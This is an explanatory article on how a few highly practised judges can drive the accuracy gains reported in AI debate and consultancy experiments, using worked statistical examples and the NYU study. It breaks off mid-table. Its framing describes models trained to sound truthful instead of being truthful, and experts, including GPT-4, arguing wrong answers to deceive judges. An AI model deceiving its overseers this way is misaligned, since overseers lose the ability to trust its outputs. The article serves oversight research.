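# When a few highly practised judges carry the accuracy gains of AI debate and consultancy experiments

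## How debate and consultancy experiments measure accuracy

Debate and consultancy are two ways of helping a person answer a question they could not answer alone. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the person, called the judge, picks one. In a consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert, who argues for one answer that may be wrong. AI safety researchers call these methods protocols and compare them by how often judges reach the right answer. They usually report one percentage per protocol, and that percentage can depend heavily on a few judges.

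Debate and consultancy experiments are part of research on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. They hypothesised that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who cannot check a claim can still learn something from watching an equally capable opponent attack it.

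Testing whether real people can do this is awkward. The experimenter needs questions with known answers to score the judge. The experts must be able to know those answers, but the judge must have no way of knowing them.

### The hidden-text task

The usual solution is a reading comprehension test in which only the experts can read the text. Michael and colleagues ran this test at New York University, with people as the experts in some sessions and the language model GPT-4 in others. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

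Both groups took their questions from the dataset in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), whose texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Hired writers read a whole text and then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. To check each question, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the text with no time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into a subset called HARD, which makes up about half of the dataset. Groups of three new readers, voting with no time limit, still got 89.1% of the HARD questions right. So people who have read the text can usually answer these questions, but the answers are difficult to find by searching for a phrase.

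The debate experiments use HARD questions about old science fiction stories. Because the plots are invented, general knowledge is almost useless. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, which suggests that the judges recognised this. The experimenters also cut the four answers to two, keeping the correct one and the wrong one that the untimed readers most often chose as the best distractor.

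The judge sees only the parts of the story that the experts quote. Software marks quotes that match the text word for word, so an expert can mislead by quoting selectively or misrepresenting what a passage means, but cannot get an invented quote marked as verified. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only the verified quotes. Without such a check, they note, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

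These experiments imitate only one way an AI system might surpass its supervisor, since the experts have read something the judge has not but need not be better at reasoning. Both research groups list this among the limits of their results.

### One question, two sessions

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question, with people as the experts in both. The question is why Pashkov, the Russian agent in the farcical spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

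The judge in the debate started at 50% for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The honest debater, who argued for the correct answer, quoted a passage in which the police arrest two Cubans with a cache of arms, and the Cubans complain of a frame-up by a "fat little Russian". The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." That looked stronger, and the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked both sides for more. After another round, the judge put 60% on the correct answer and wanted to know how the frame-up worked. The honest debater then quoted the decisive line, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge remarked that this evidence came later in the story than the opponent's and that the opponent had not contested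 it. The judge ended the debate after three rounds with 99% on the correct answer.

In the consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. Over eleven turns, the consultant kept leading the judge back to the "disturbance" line. The judge tried to get around this by asking what a dishonest expert would cite for the other answer, then by asking for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant did mention the arrest of the Cubans, but called it a tough sell as evidence. Neither of them mentioned the invoice on the car seat, although one of the consultant's quotations begins only a few lines after it. The judge finally voted 60% for the wrong answer, adding that some evidence might still be hidden.

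Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked their transcripts, so the pair illustrates how sessions run but not how often they end this way. It also shows why a debate includes a second expert, who has a reason to bring up the invoice, whereas a judge in a consultancy has to guess that there is an invoice to ask about.

The judges in this study gave probabilities because their score depended on them. A judge's score was

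$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the deduction for length, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 99% on the correct answer scores almost 0, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. The rule rewards honest estimates and discourages endless sessions, which would otherwise let the judge reconstruct the whole story. For accuracy, though, all that counts is which answer the judge favoured at the end. The 60% vote in the consultancy is one wrong judgment, exactly as a 99% vote would have been.

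Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length at three rounds. They allowed a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge had the same amount to read under either protocol.

### Why the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time

In consultancy experiments, the consultant defends the wrong answer in half of the sessions. If consultants always defended the correct answer, a judge could score 100% by always agreeing, and accuracy would measure only the judge's trust. With an even split, a judge who always agrees, never agrees or flips a coin is right 50% of the time. In a debate, exactly one of the two debaters defends the correct answer, so guessing gives 50% there too. A difference in accuracy between the two protocols therefore cannot come from different odds of guessing correctly. To get the even split, Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's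 answer at random, while Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for both answers and averaged the accuracies.

The accuracy measured for consultancy can depend heavily on how often the consultant argues for the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. A table in the paper also splits the consultancies by whether the consultant was right. Its session counts and rounded percentages imply an accuracy of about 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. With only truthful consultants, consultancy would have beaten debate by about 14 percentage points.

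Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so they let the model argue for the answer it actually produced. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, and accept that a real model may be right more than half of the time. Consultancy is still a natural baseline because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a similarly structured situation. But debate's advantage over a consultant who is wrong half of the time may be smaller against a more reliable one.

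### From sessions to a percentage

Most judges in these studies sit through several sessions, and some sit through many more than others. Let $n_j$ be the number of judgments that judge *j* made under a protocol, and $a_j$ the fraction of them that were correct. Pooled accuracy is

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_j n_j a_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The top line is just the number of correct judgments and the bottom line the number of all judgments, so busy judges count for more. Judge-averaged accuracy is the plain mean of the individual accuracies. With *J* judges,

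$$A_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j a_j$$

and each judge counts once.

In a hypothetical study with three judges, one makes 40 judgments and gets 38 right (95%), while the other two each make five and get three right (60%). Pooled accuracy is 44 out of 50, or 88%, and judge-averaged accuracy is about 72%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the study's judgments as a whole and the second describes its average judge. They agree when all judges make the same number of judgments, or when that number is uncorrelated with accuracy. Judge-averaging gives a judge with two judgments as much weight as a judge with forty, even though an accuracy based on two judgments is mostly noise.

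The protocol gain is accuracy under debate minus accuracy under consultancy, and it also has a pooled and a judge-averaged version. Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) distinguish an average that weights every participant equally from one that weights every hospital equally. They show that, for a difference between two percentages, the two versions differ when the treatment's effect varies with the size of the hospital. Similarly, the two protocol gains differ when the judges with the most sessions benefit from debate more, or less, than the others. This assumes that each judge supplies the same share of the sessions under both protocols, which is not always true in the experiments. The choice of average can matter a good deal.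 When Kahan and colleagues re-analysed a published trial, the odds ratio (where 1 would mean no effect) was 1.83 with one kind of average (p = 0.03) and 1.38 with another (p = 0.17).

In debate experiments the headline is usually the pooled figure. Rahman and colleagues' 70.1% and 60.0% are percentages of 448 sessions each, and Michael and colleagues' 84% for debate against 74% for consultancy are likewise percentages of sessions. The standard way to ask whether such a gap could be luck is a test of two proportions, which computes

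$$z = \frac{A_D - A_C}{\sqrt{A(1-A)\left(\frac{1}{N_D}+\frac{1}{N_C}\right)}}$$

Here $A_D$ and $A_C$ are the pooled accuracies under debate and consultancy, $N_D$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of sessions, and $A$ is the accuracy over all sessions together. Values beyond about 1.96 count as significant at the usual 5% level. The calculation treats all 896 sessions as independent and gives about 3.2 for Rahman and colleagues' numbers. The formula doesn't include the number of judges, so the result would be the same if 896 different people had judged one session each.

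Two sessions are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Sessions with the same judge are unlikely to be independent, because some judges tend to be more accurate than others. Michael and colleagues concede in a footnote that the assumption of independence is "not strictly true" of their data, and they add robustness checks. Treating dependent observations as independent is an error that biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in a single journal issue and suspected it in another 36%.

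*A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) analyses 354 nerve cells from nine mice. Treating the cells as independent gives p = 0.024 for the difference between treated and untreated animals. Averaging the cells within each mouse, so that each mouse counts once, gives p = 0.12. One untreated mouse had only two measured cells, and averaging by mouse raises its weight in the untreated group's average from 1.2% to 20%. Each mouse received only one treatment, but the same judge can work under both protocols, and some of that judge's general skill then cancels out of the protocol gain. The distortion may therefore be smaller for judges, but the test of two proportions cannot measure its size.

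By 2026, many experiments, including that of Elasky and colleagues, used a weaker language model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on using debate with such a judge to train models. Researchers still run studies with human judges, now with larger pools. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 369 people, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 human decisions. In both studies each participant judged only one debate, so pooled accuracy is the same as accuracy averaged across judges.

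## Three ways a few judges can produce a protocol's advantage

When the same people judge many sessions each, a few of them can influence the protocol gain in three ways. The first is unequal volume, where they judge far more sessions than everyone else. The second is a composition effect, where they judge a larger share of the debates than of the consultancies, so a difference between people looks like a difference between protocols. The third is a judge-by-protocol interaction, where debate actually helps them more than it helps the other judges. All three can be present in one study, and they can't be identified from the pooled percentages alone.

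### Skill and volume on their own

In a hypothetical study, eight judges each judge 20 debates and 20 consultancies. Two are veterans who get 95% of their sessions right, and the other six get 75% right. Each judge is equally accurate in debate and consultancy, so pooled accuracy is 80% under both protocols. Without the veterans, it would be 75% under both. The veterans therefore raise accuracy by five points under each protocol, which leaves the difference between the protocols at zero.

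Now suppose each veteran judges 40 debates and 40 consultancies, while the others judge 12 of each. Pooled accuracy rises to 85.5% under both protocols. That figure is a poor guide to how accurate six of the eight judges are, but the gain is still zero because the extra veteran sessions raise both averages equally.

Judges can easily end up with unequal workloads by accident. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how professional translators rate the output of competing machine translation systems. They note that many rating platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, by default set no limit on how many items one person can rate, so the fastest raters may rate a large share of the items. They recommend equal workloads, but treat the mix of systems each rater sees as a separate problem. A lenient rater who receives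 most of one system's translations will raise that system's score, even when all raters do the same amount of work.

### A gain that no judge has

In a debate study, the equivalent of the lenient rater is a skilled judge who gets an unusually large share of the debates. Suppose the eight judges are the same, but each veteran judges 40 debates and 20 consultancies, and each of the others judges 12 debates and 20 consultancies. In case A, everyone's skill is as before. In case B, the veterans get only 80% of their consultancies right.

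| | Debates right (both cases) | Consultancies right, case A | Consultancies right, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 veterans | 38 of 40 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Each of 6 others | 9 of 12 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Pooled accuracy | 130 of 152 (85.5%) | 128 of 160 (80.0%) | 122 of 160 (76.25%) |
| Judge-averaged accuracy | 80% | 80% | 76.25% |

In case A, debate beats consultancy by 5.5 points, although each judge is equally accurate under both protocols. The veterans are 20 points more accurate than the other judges, and they judge 52.6% of the debates but only 25% of the consultancies. This 27.6-point difference in their share accounts for the whole gain (0.276 × 20 ≈ 5.5 points).

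This gain comes only from the schedule. It would have disappeared if the experimenters had given the veterans a quarter of the debates as well. An organisation that moved all eight judges from consultancy to debate would get no more right answers than before.

Scheduling can make this possible in real experiments. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but only developed their consultancy baseline in June. During that time they hired new people, others' availability changed, and some worked much faster than the rest. They acknowledge that the mix of judges therefore differed somewhat between debates and consultancies. This does not show that the better judges took more of the debates. They could equally have taken more of the consultancies, which would have hidden part of debate's advantage.

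Medical statisticians have names for both problems, which Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) review in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*. A cluster is a set of observations that belong together, such as one judge's sessions. Cluster size is "informative" if results vary with the number of observations in the cluster, as when judges with more sessions are more accurate. "Confounding by cluster" is the composition effect. In one of their examples, heavier babies tend to have higher IQs in childhood. Families differ in social and economic circumstances that may affect both weight and IQ, so the association may not hold between siblings. Comparing siblings removes the effect of whatever the family has in common, and comparing a judge's debates with the same judge's consultancies removes the effect of that judge's general skill. In case A, the difference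 in accuracy is zero in all eight of these within-judge comparisons.

### Simpson's paradox

Case A is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives an example from early COVID-19 data. The overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate in every age group was higher in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients were more likely to die.

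Case A is an example of Yule's association paradox, in which an association in the pooled data disappears within the subgroups. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but not when compared with people who drank the same amount the night before. In a debate study, comparing sessions with the same judge is like comparing people who drank the same amount.

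Suppose case A changes slightly, so that each veteran gets 37 of 40 debates right instead of 38, and each of the others gets 8 of 12 instead of 9. All eight judges are now less accurate in debate than in consultancy. But pooled accuracy is still slightly higher for debate, at 122 out of 152 (80.3%), than for consultancy, at 80.0%.

Complete reversals are probably rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at no more than 3%, though real schedules may not resemble the simulated data. Even without a reversal, a composition effect can add several points to a gain.

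The paradox can't occur if every judge has the same ratio of debates to consultancies, because the pooled gain, measured in percentage points, then lies between the smallest and largest gains of the individual judges. Experimenters can arrange this in advance. Riley and colleagues compared two ways of balancing the work of translation raters, and strongly recommend giving each rater every system's translation of the same document. The alternative is to give each rater equally many translations from each system, but possibly of different documents. Hidden-text experiments have to use different documents, because a judge who has seen a debate about a story knows too much to judge a consultancy about it. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story for this reason.

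Balance offers less protection when a study reports odds ratios, as many statistical models do. Suppose two judges have equal numbers of debates and consultancies. One gets 90% of debates and 75% of consultancies right, and the other gets 75% and 50%. Each judge's odds of being correct are three times as high in debate (9 against 3 for one, 3 against 1 for the other). But pooling their judgments gives accuracies of 82.5% and 62.5%, and an odds ratio of about 2.8, which is lower than either judge's own despite the balanced schedule.

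### Standardising by judge

If the schedule was unbalanced, analysts can correct for it afterwards by standardisation. They calculate each judge's accuracy under each protocol, then average across judges using the same weights for both protocols. Equal weights give the judge-averaged gain, but analysts can also weight each judge by their share of the consultancies. In case A, any set of weights gives a gain of zero.

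Standardisation only works for judges who have worked under both protocols. Rahman and colleagues' participants completed 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on average. If each average covers only people who completed at least one session of that kind, dividing the 448 sessions under each protocol by these averages gives about 68 judges for consultancy and 51 for debate. In that case, at least 17 people judged consultancies but no debates, so their individual gains can't be calculated.

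The same study contains some evidence against a composition effect. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 supplied 52% of the debates and 51% of the consultancies, so the mix of beliefs was almost the same in both. Judges also answered before each session began, and they were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies. That 1.8-point difference is small next to the final gain of 10.1 points. The check is imperfect because the first answer mostly measures what people already knew about COVID-19, and a composition effect could also come from differences in how well they recognise a bad argument.

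In the study by Carro and colleagues, the consultancy judges had the head start. Before the session, 41.3% of the judges assigned to debate chose the right answer, against 51.3% of those assigned to consultancy. Afterwards the figures were 57.6% and 48.8%. Debate finished 8.9 points ahead, but its judges improved by 16.3 points while the consultancy judges got 2.5 points worse. The final accuracies may therefore understate how much debate helped, although a group that starts below 50% also has more room to improve.

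Standardising by judge also does not remove other differences between the protocols. If the consultancies came later in the study than the debates, the same judge may have been more practised by then, and the questions may have been easier or harder.

### A gain that only two judges have

In case B, the veterans are 15 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the other six judges gain nothing. The pooled gain is 9.3 points, the judge-averaged gain is 3.75 and the median judge's gain is zero.

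Part of the 9.3 points is still a composition effect, because the veterans still judge more than half of the debates. Let $w_j^D$ and $w_j^C$ be judge *j*'s share of all debates and of all consultancies, and let $a_j^D$ and $a_j^C$ be that judge's accuracy in each. The pooled gain then splits into two sums:

$$\text{Pooled gain} = \sum_j w_j^C\,(a_j^D - a_j^C) + \sum_j (w_j^D - w_j^C)\,a_j^D$$

The first sum is the average of the judges' own gains, weighted by their shares of the consultancies. It is zero in case A and 3.75 points in case B. The second sum measures the effect of giving some judges a larger share of the debates, and it is 5.5 points in both cases.

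The split depends on the weights. If the analyst instead weights judges by their shares of the debates, the veterans count for 52.6% rather than 25%, and the standardised gain in case B is 7.9 points. Both answers are legitimate, but they describe different groups of judges. A group of only veterans would gain 15 points, and a group without any would gain nothing. To gain 9.3 points, a group would have to be 62% veterans, which is more than their share under either protocol.

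If the veterans judged 40 sessions of each kind and the others 12 of each, there would be no composition effect, but the pooled gain would again be 7.9 points. The judge-averaged gain would still be 3.75. So unequal volume can magnify a gain made by the busiest judges, but it can't create a gain where no judge has one.

Unlike the gain in case A, the veterans' 15-point gain would remain under any schedule. If the two of them switched from consultancy to debate, their error rate would fall from 20% to 5%. Debate helps them, and an organisation whose judges could all be like them should use it. But it would be a mistake to tell the other six that debate will make them more accurate.

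In both case A and case B, removing the two veterans leaves an accuracy of 75% under each protocol. Taking judges out of the data, as a leave-one-judge-out analysis does, can therefore show that a gain depends on certain judges without showing whether their own accuracy improved. Checking that requires comparing their accuracy under each protocol. The example treats these percentages as the judges' true skill, but in a real study the difference between 19 and 16 correct answers out of 20 could easily be luck.

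### Evidence that judges gain unequally

Published results suggest that interactions are common, though most of the evidence compares groups of people or different AI models rather than individual human judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for those sceptical of the scientific consensus. The advantage was statistically significant only in the mainstream group, but that doesn't establish an interaction, because the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A calculation from the published percentages and session counts, treating all sessions as independent, gives z ≈ 1.7 for that difference, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

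Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident at the start benefited more from debate. Each participant judged only one debate, so none judged more than another, but we also can't calculate an individual judge's gain, because that requires seeing the same person under both protocols. Such a study can show that unconfident people gain more than confident ones, but not that two particular people account for most of the gain.

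With AI models as judges, researchers can give every judge the same questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which two AI experts try to settle their disagreement and may change their minds. Their protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger tiers. They suggest that stronger judges can follow a complicated debate and learn something from the conflict itself. If each tier counts equally, the average difference is almost exactly zero, which is misleading because the protocol helps some judges and harms others.

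Most judges can benefit from a protocol even when there is an interaction. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports on five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker AI judge. Debate beat consultancy by about 16, 14 and 14 points in three pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each category of answer equal weight. The median pairing gains 14 points, whereas the median judge in case B gains nothing. But the debaters changed along with the judges, so the judges may not be the only reason for the differences.

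### A veteran who excels only at consultancy

Judging a debate and judging a consultancy may take different skills. By the time Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions, their participants were experienced with debate but still learning to handle consultants. Judges learned tactics such as asking the consultant to extend particular quotes, with line numbers, or presenting a story that supported the opposite answer. Both honest and dishonest consultants then tried harder to find evidence against that story, which gave the judge more chances to catch a dishonest consultant in a lie. These tactics are probably less useful in a debate, where an opponent has a reason to supply the missing evidence.

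Suppose the two veterans in the invented study have mastered such tactics. They get 95% of consultancies right but only 80% of debates (32 of 40 each). The other six judges get 75% of consultancies right and 83.3% of debates (10 of 12 each). Pooled accuracy is 81.6% for debate (124 of 152) and 80.0% for consultancy. The pooled gain is only 1.6 points, even though six of the eight judges gain 8.3 points each, because the veterans lose 15 points each.

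Like case B, this is an interaction, but here the veterans' results work against debate. A small composition effect also works against debate, because the veterans judge most of the debates and are slightly worse at them than everyone else. The direction of a composition effect therefore depends on how good the judges are at the protocol they judge more often, not on their overall skill.

### A ceiling that hides a veteran's gain

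A judge who is already close to the highest possible accuracy can't gain much from any protocol. This ceiling may be below 100%, because some questions have a debatable or mistaken official answer. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct, and used the replies to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. They note that the true ceiling could be higher, since participants may guess which answer the question writer had in mind. The two most accurate judges in the study got all 36 of their human debates right.

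If the ceiling is 92.5%, a veteran who gets 90% of consultancies right can gain at most 2.5 points from debate, while a novice who gets 70% right can gain up to 22.5. A study might then find that debate helps novices far more than veterans, when harder questions would have shown that it helps both.

The choice of scale matters even when nobody reaches the ceiling. Suppose debate takes a veteran from 90% to 95% and a novice from 70% to 85%. The novice gains three times as many percentage points, but both make half as many mistakes as before. There is therefore an interaction between debate and experience in percentage points, but not in the proportion of mistakes avoided. Points are better for estimating how many wrong decisions debate would prevent in 100 sessions, while the proportion is more useful for judging whether debate works equally well for both people.

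A veteran judge whose accuracy is already at the ceiling may also benefit in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with human experts, debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. A judge who is right 95% of the time under both protocols but needs fewer rounds with debate has a protocol gain of zero and still saves time.

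## Removing judges one at a time: the NYU debate study

Two judges in Michael and colleagues' study at New York University never got a debate between human experts wrong. They judged 36 of these debates, almost a quarter of the total. The published figures let us calculate debate's accuracy without these two judges, but only roughly estimate its remaining advantage over consultancy.

### The study and its results

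Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but competed for places on a leaderboard. After each session they learned the correct answer so they could improve their strategy. The researchers wanted to know how well debate works among people who have become good at it, and did not try to recruit typical judges.

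They collected 413 sessions in four settings.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for staying at 50%. Michael and colleagues report that judges were 84% accurate in human debate and 74% accurate in human consultancy (p = 0.04). They found no significant difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy.

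One reason for the contrast is that GPT-4 was bad at convincing judges of wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, but only 74% when it argued for the correct one. GPT-4 was also bad at finding evidence. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in debates between people.

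Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of each wrong judgment in the human sessions, some of which had more than one. In 38% of the misjudged debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. The most common problem in misjudged consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more careful judge could therefore have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, so some judges could do much better than others.

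The judges differed in accuracy. Each judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of their human debates, and two were right in all of them. In a comment on habryka's (2023) forum post *Debate helps supervise human experts*, a co-author of the paper with the username phone.spinning identified these two as "Julian and I". Julian is Julian Michael, one of the paper's three lead authors, so both judges had helped to run the study. The comment put the pair's share of all correct human debate judgments at about 20%, but the true share, calculated from the counts below, is closer to 28%.

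In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) presented the result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough. He cautioned that the study covered only one domain.

### How close the result was to the threshold

The paper gives accuracies as rounded percentages, but we can infer the counts from its table of mistakes. In that table, every consultancy percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 wrong judgments, and the debate percentages fit 24. If the table covers every mistake, judges were right in 130 of 154 debates (84.4%) and 71 of 96 consultancies (74.0%). The protocol gain is then 10.5 percentage points, and a test of two proportions gives p = 0.043, in line with the reported 0.04.

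A very small change to the counts or the test could push that result past the usual 0.05 threshold. With one fewer correctly judged debate, p would be 0.059. With one fewer incorrectly judged consultancy, it would be 0.060. The paper's appendix lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and including the extra one would give p = 0.040 if it was judged correctly but 0.056 if it wasn't. Some statistical software also applies a "continuity correction" by default, which makes the test stricter and gives p = 0.06 on the original counts.

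All of these calculations treat the sessions as independent. On that assumption, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to 21 points. Even before considering who the judges were, the study is therefore compatible with anything from almost no advantage for debate to a very large one.

This also means the p-value is a poor guide to which judges matter. If one wrong consultancy can decide whether the result is significant, removing even an unremarkable judge can change its significance. The change in the accuracy gain, in percentage points, is more informative.

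### The procedure

A leave-one-judge-out analysis measures how far the gain depends on each person:

1. Calculate the protocol gain from everyone's sessions, along with its p-value or standard error.
2. Choose one judge and delete all of that judge's debates and consultancies.
3. Recalculate the accuracy under each protocol, the gain and its test from the sessions that remain.
4. Put the judge back, and do the same for every other judge in turn.
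5. Report all the results, including the lowest and highest gains and the judge whose removal moves the gain most.

An analyst who removes a judge has to remove that judge's results from both protocols. In case A of the invented study above, every judge is equally accurate under both protocols. But if an analyst deleted only the veterans' debates, accuracy would be 75% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Debate would appear five points worse only because the veterans' consultancies were still counted.

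Economists use the same procedure for data that come in clusters, such as pupils in schools or workers in firms. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing such data, recommends showing the results in a table or histogram. It also warns that if the estimate can't be calculated without one of the clusters, the original estimate probably shouldn't be trusted. That would happen in a debate study if one person had judged all the consultancies.

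A short formula shows how much any one judge can change pooled accuracy. Let $A$ be the pooled accuracy under a protocol, $w$ the judge's share of the judgments and $a$ the judge's own accuracy. The accuracy of everyone else is $(A - wa)/(1 - w)$, so removing the judge changes pooled accuracy by

$$\frac{w(A - a)}{1 - w}$$

The change is negative if the judge is more accurate than the pool, positive if the judge is less accurate, and zero if the two are equally accurate, however many sessions the judge supplied. Its size grows faster than the judge's share of the sessions. For the same gap in accuracy, removing a judge with half of the sessions has nine times the effect of removing one with a tenth, because $w/(1-w)$ is 1 instead of 0.11.

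The change in the protocol gain is this quantity for debate minus the same quantity for consultancy. Removing a judge who is ten points more accurate than the pool under both protocols, and who made the same share of the judgments under each, therefore leaves the gain unchanged.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, similarly distinguish clusters with high leverage, whose removal could change the estimate substantially, from influential clusters, whose removal actually does. If each judge is treated as a cluster in a simple comparison of two accuracies, a judge's leverage is their share of the debates plus their share of the consultancies. The average leverage is 2 divided by the number of judges. The paper suggests that twice the average is probably not high, but five times the average probably is.

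Leverage is useful because analysts can check it before they look at anyone's accuracy. It shows which judges have enough sessions to dominate the result, but not whether they do.

### The jackknife standard error

The results of a leave-one-judge-out analysis also provide a standard error that takes account of the judges. If $G$ is the gain from all $J$ judges, and $G_{(-j)}$ is the gain without judge $j$, the jackknife standard error is

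$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{J-1}{J}\sum_{j}\left(G_{(-j)} - G\right)^2}$$

The standard error is small if removing judges hardly changes the gain, and large if one or two removals change it a lot, because a different group of judges might then have produced a very different gain.

In case B of the invented study, where only the two veterans benefit from debate, the pooled gain is 9.3 points. Removing one veteran lowers it to 6.4, and removing one of the other judges raises it to 10.0. Removing each of the eight judges in turn therefore gives two changes of −2.8 points and six of +0.7. With these changes, the formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points.

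The gain is 2.25 times this standard error. With only eight judges, the usual practice is to compare that ratio with a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which requires a larger ratio for the same p-value than the test of two proportions does. This gives p = 0.059, while the test of two proportions, which ignores which judge made each decision, gives p = 0.038 for the same data.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend jackknife standard errors "essentially all the time" for clustered data. In simulations, these errors tend to be more reliable than the most widely used alternative, especially when clusters differ a lot. Standard methods can produce far too many significant results when a few clusters are much larger than the rest, as in a study where a few judges make far more judgments than the others.

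Michael and colleagues do not report a jackknife standard error. If all 19 participants judged human sessions, that standard error would have to be below about 5.0 points for the 10.5-point gain to be significant at the 5% level. The test of two proportions implies a standard error of about 5.2 points. If the jackknife gave the same figure, p would be about 0.06 instead of 0.04, only because 19 judges provide less certainty than 250 independent sessions. Michael and colleagues checked their result with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges and got p = 0.0487.

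A jackknife can't show why debate came out ahead. In case A, the pooled gain is 5.5 points with a jackknife standard error of only 1.7, so it looks solid, but it is due entirely to the schedule, and no judge does any better with debate than with consultancy. Real data would produce larger standard errors, because the invented judges perform exactly to their level of skill, without luck. But an unbalanced schedule could still produce a consistent difference between the protocols in a real study.

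Analysts can address this by applying the same procedure to a gain that compares each judge only with themselves. In case A, that gain is zero whichever judge they leave out. The equivalent in a regression is to give each judge a separate baseline, called a fixed effect. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cautions that fixed effects rarely remove all the dependence between observations in a cluster. For example, a judge's skill might matter more in debates than in consultancies, which a single baseline can't capture. So it is still worth calculating a standard error that allows for clustering.

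### Why pairs matter

Removing one judge at a time can miss a problem that two judges share. The table shows how the pooled gain changes in cases A and B, in percentage points.

| Judges removed | Gain in case A | Gain in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 9.3 |
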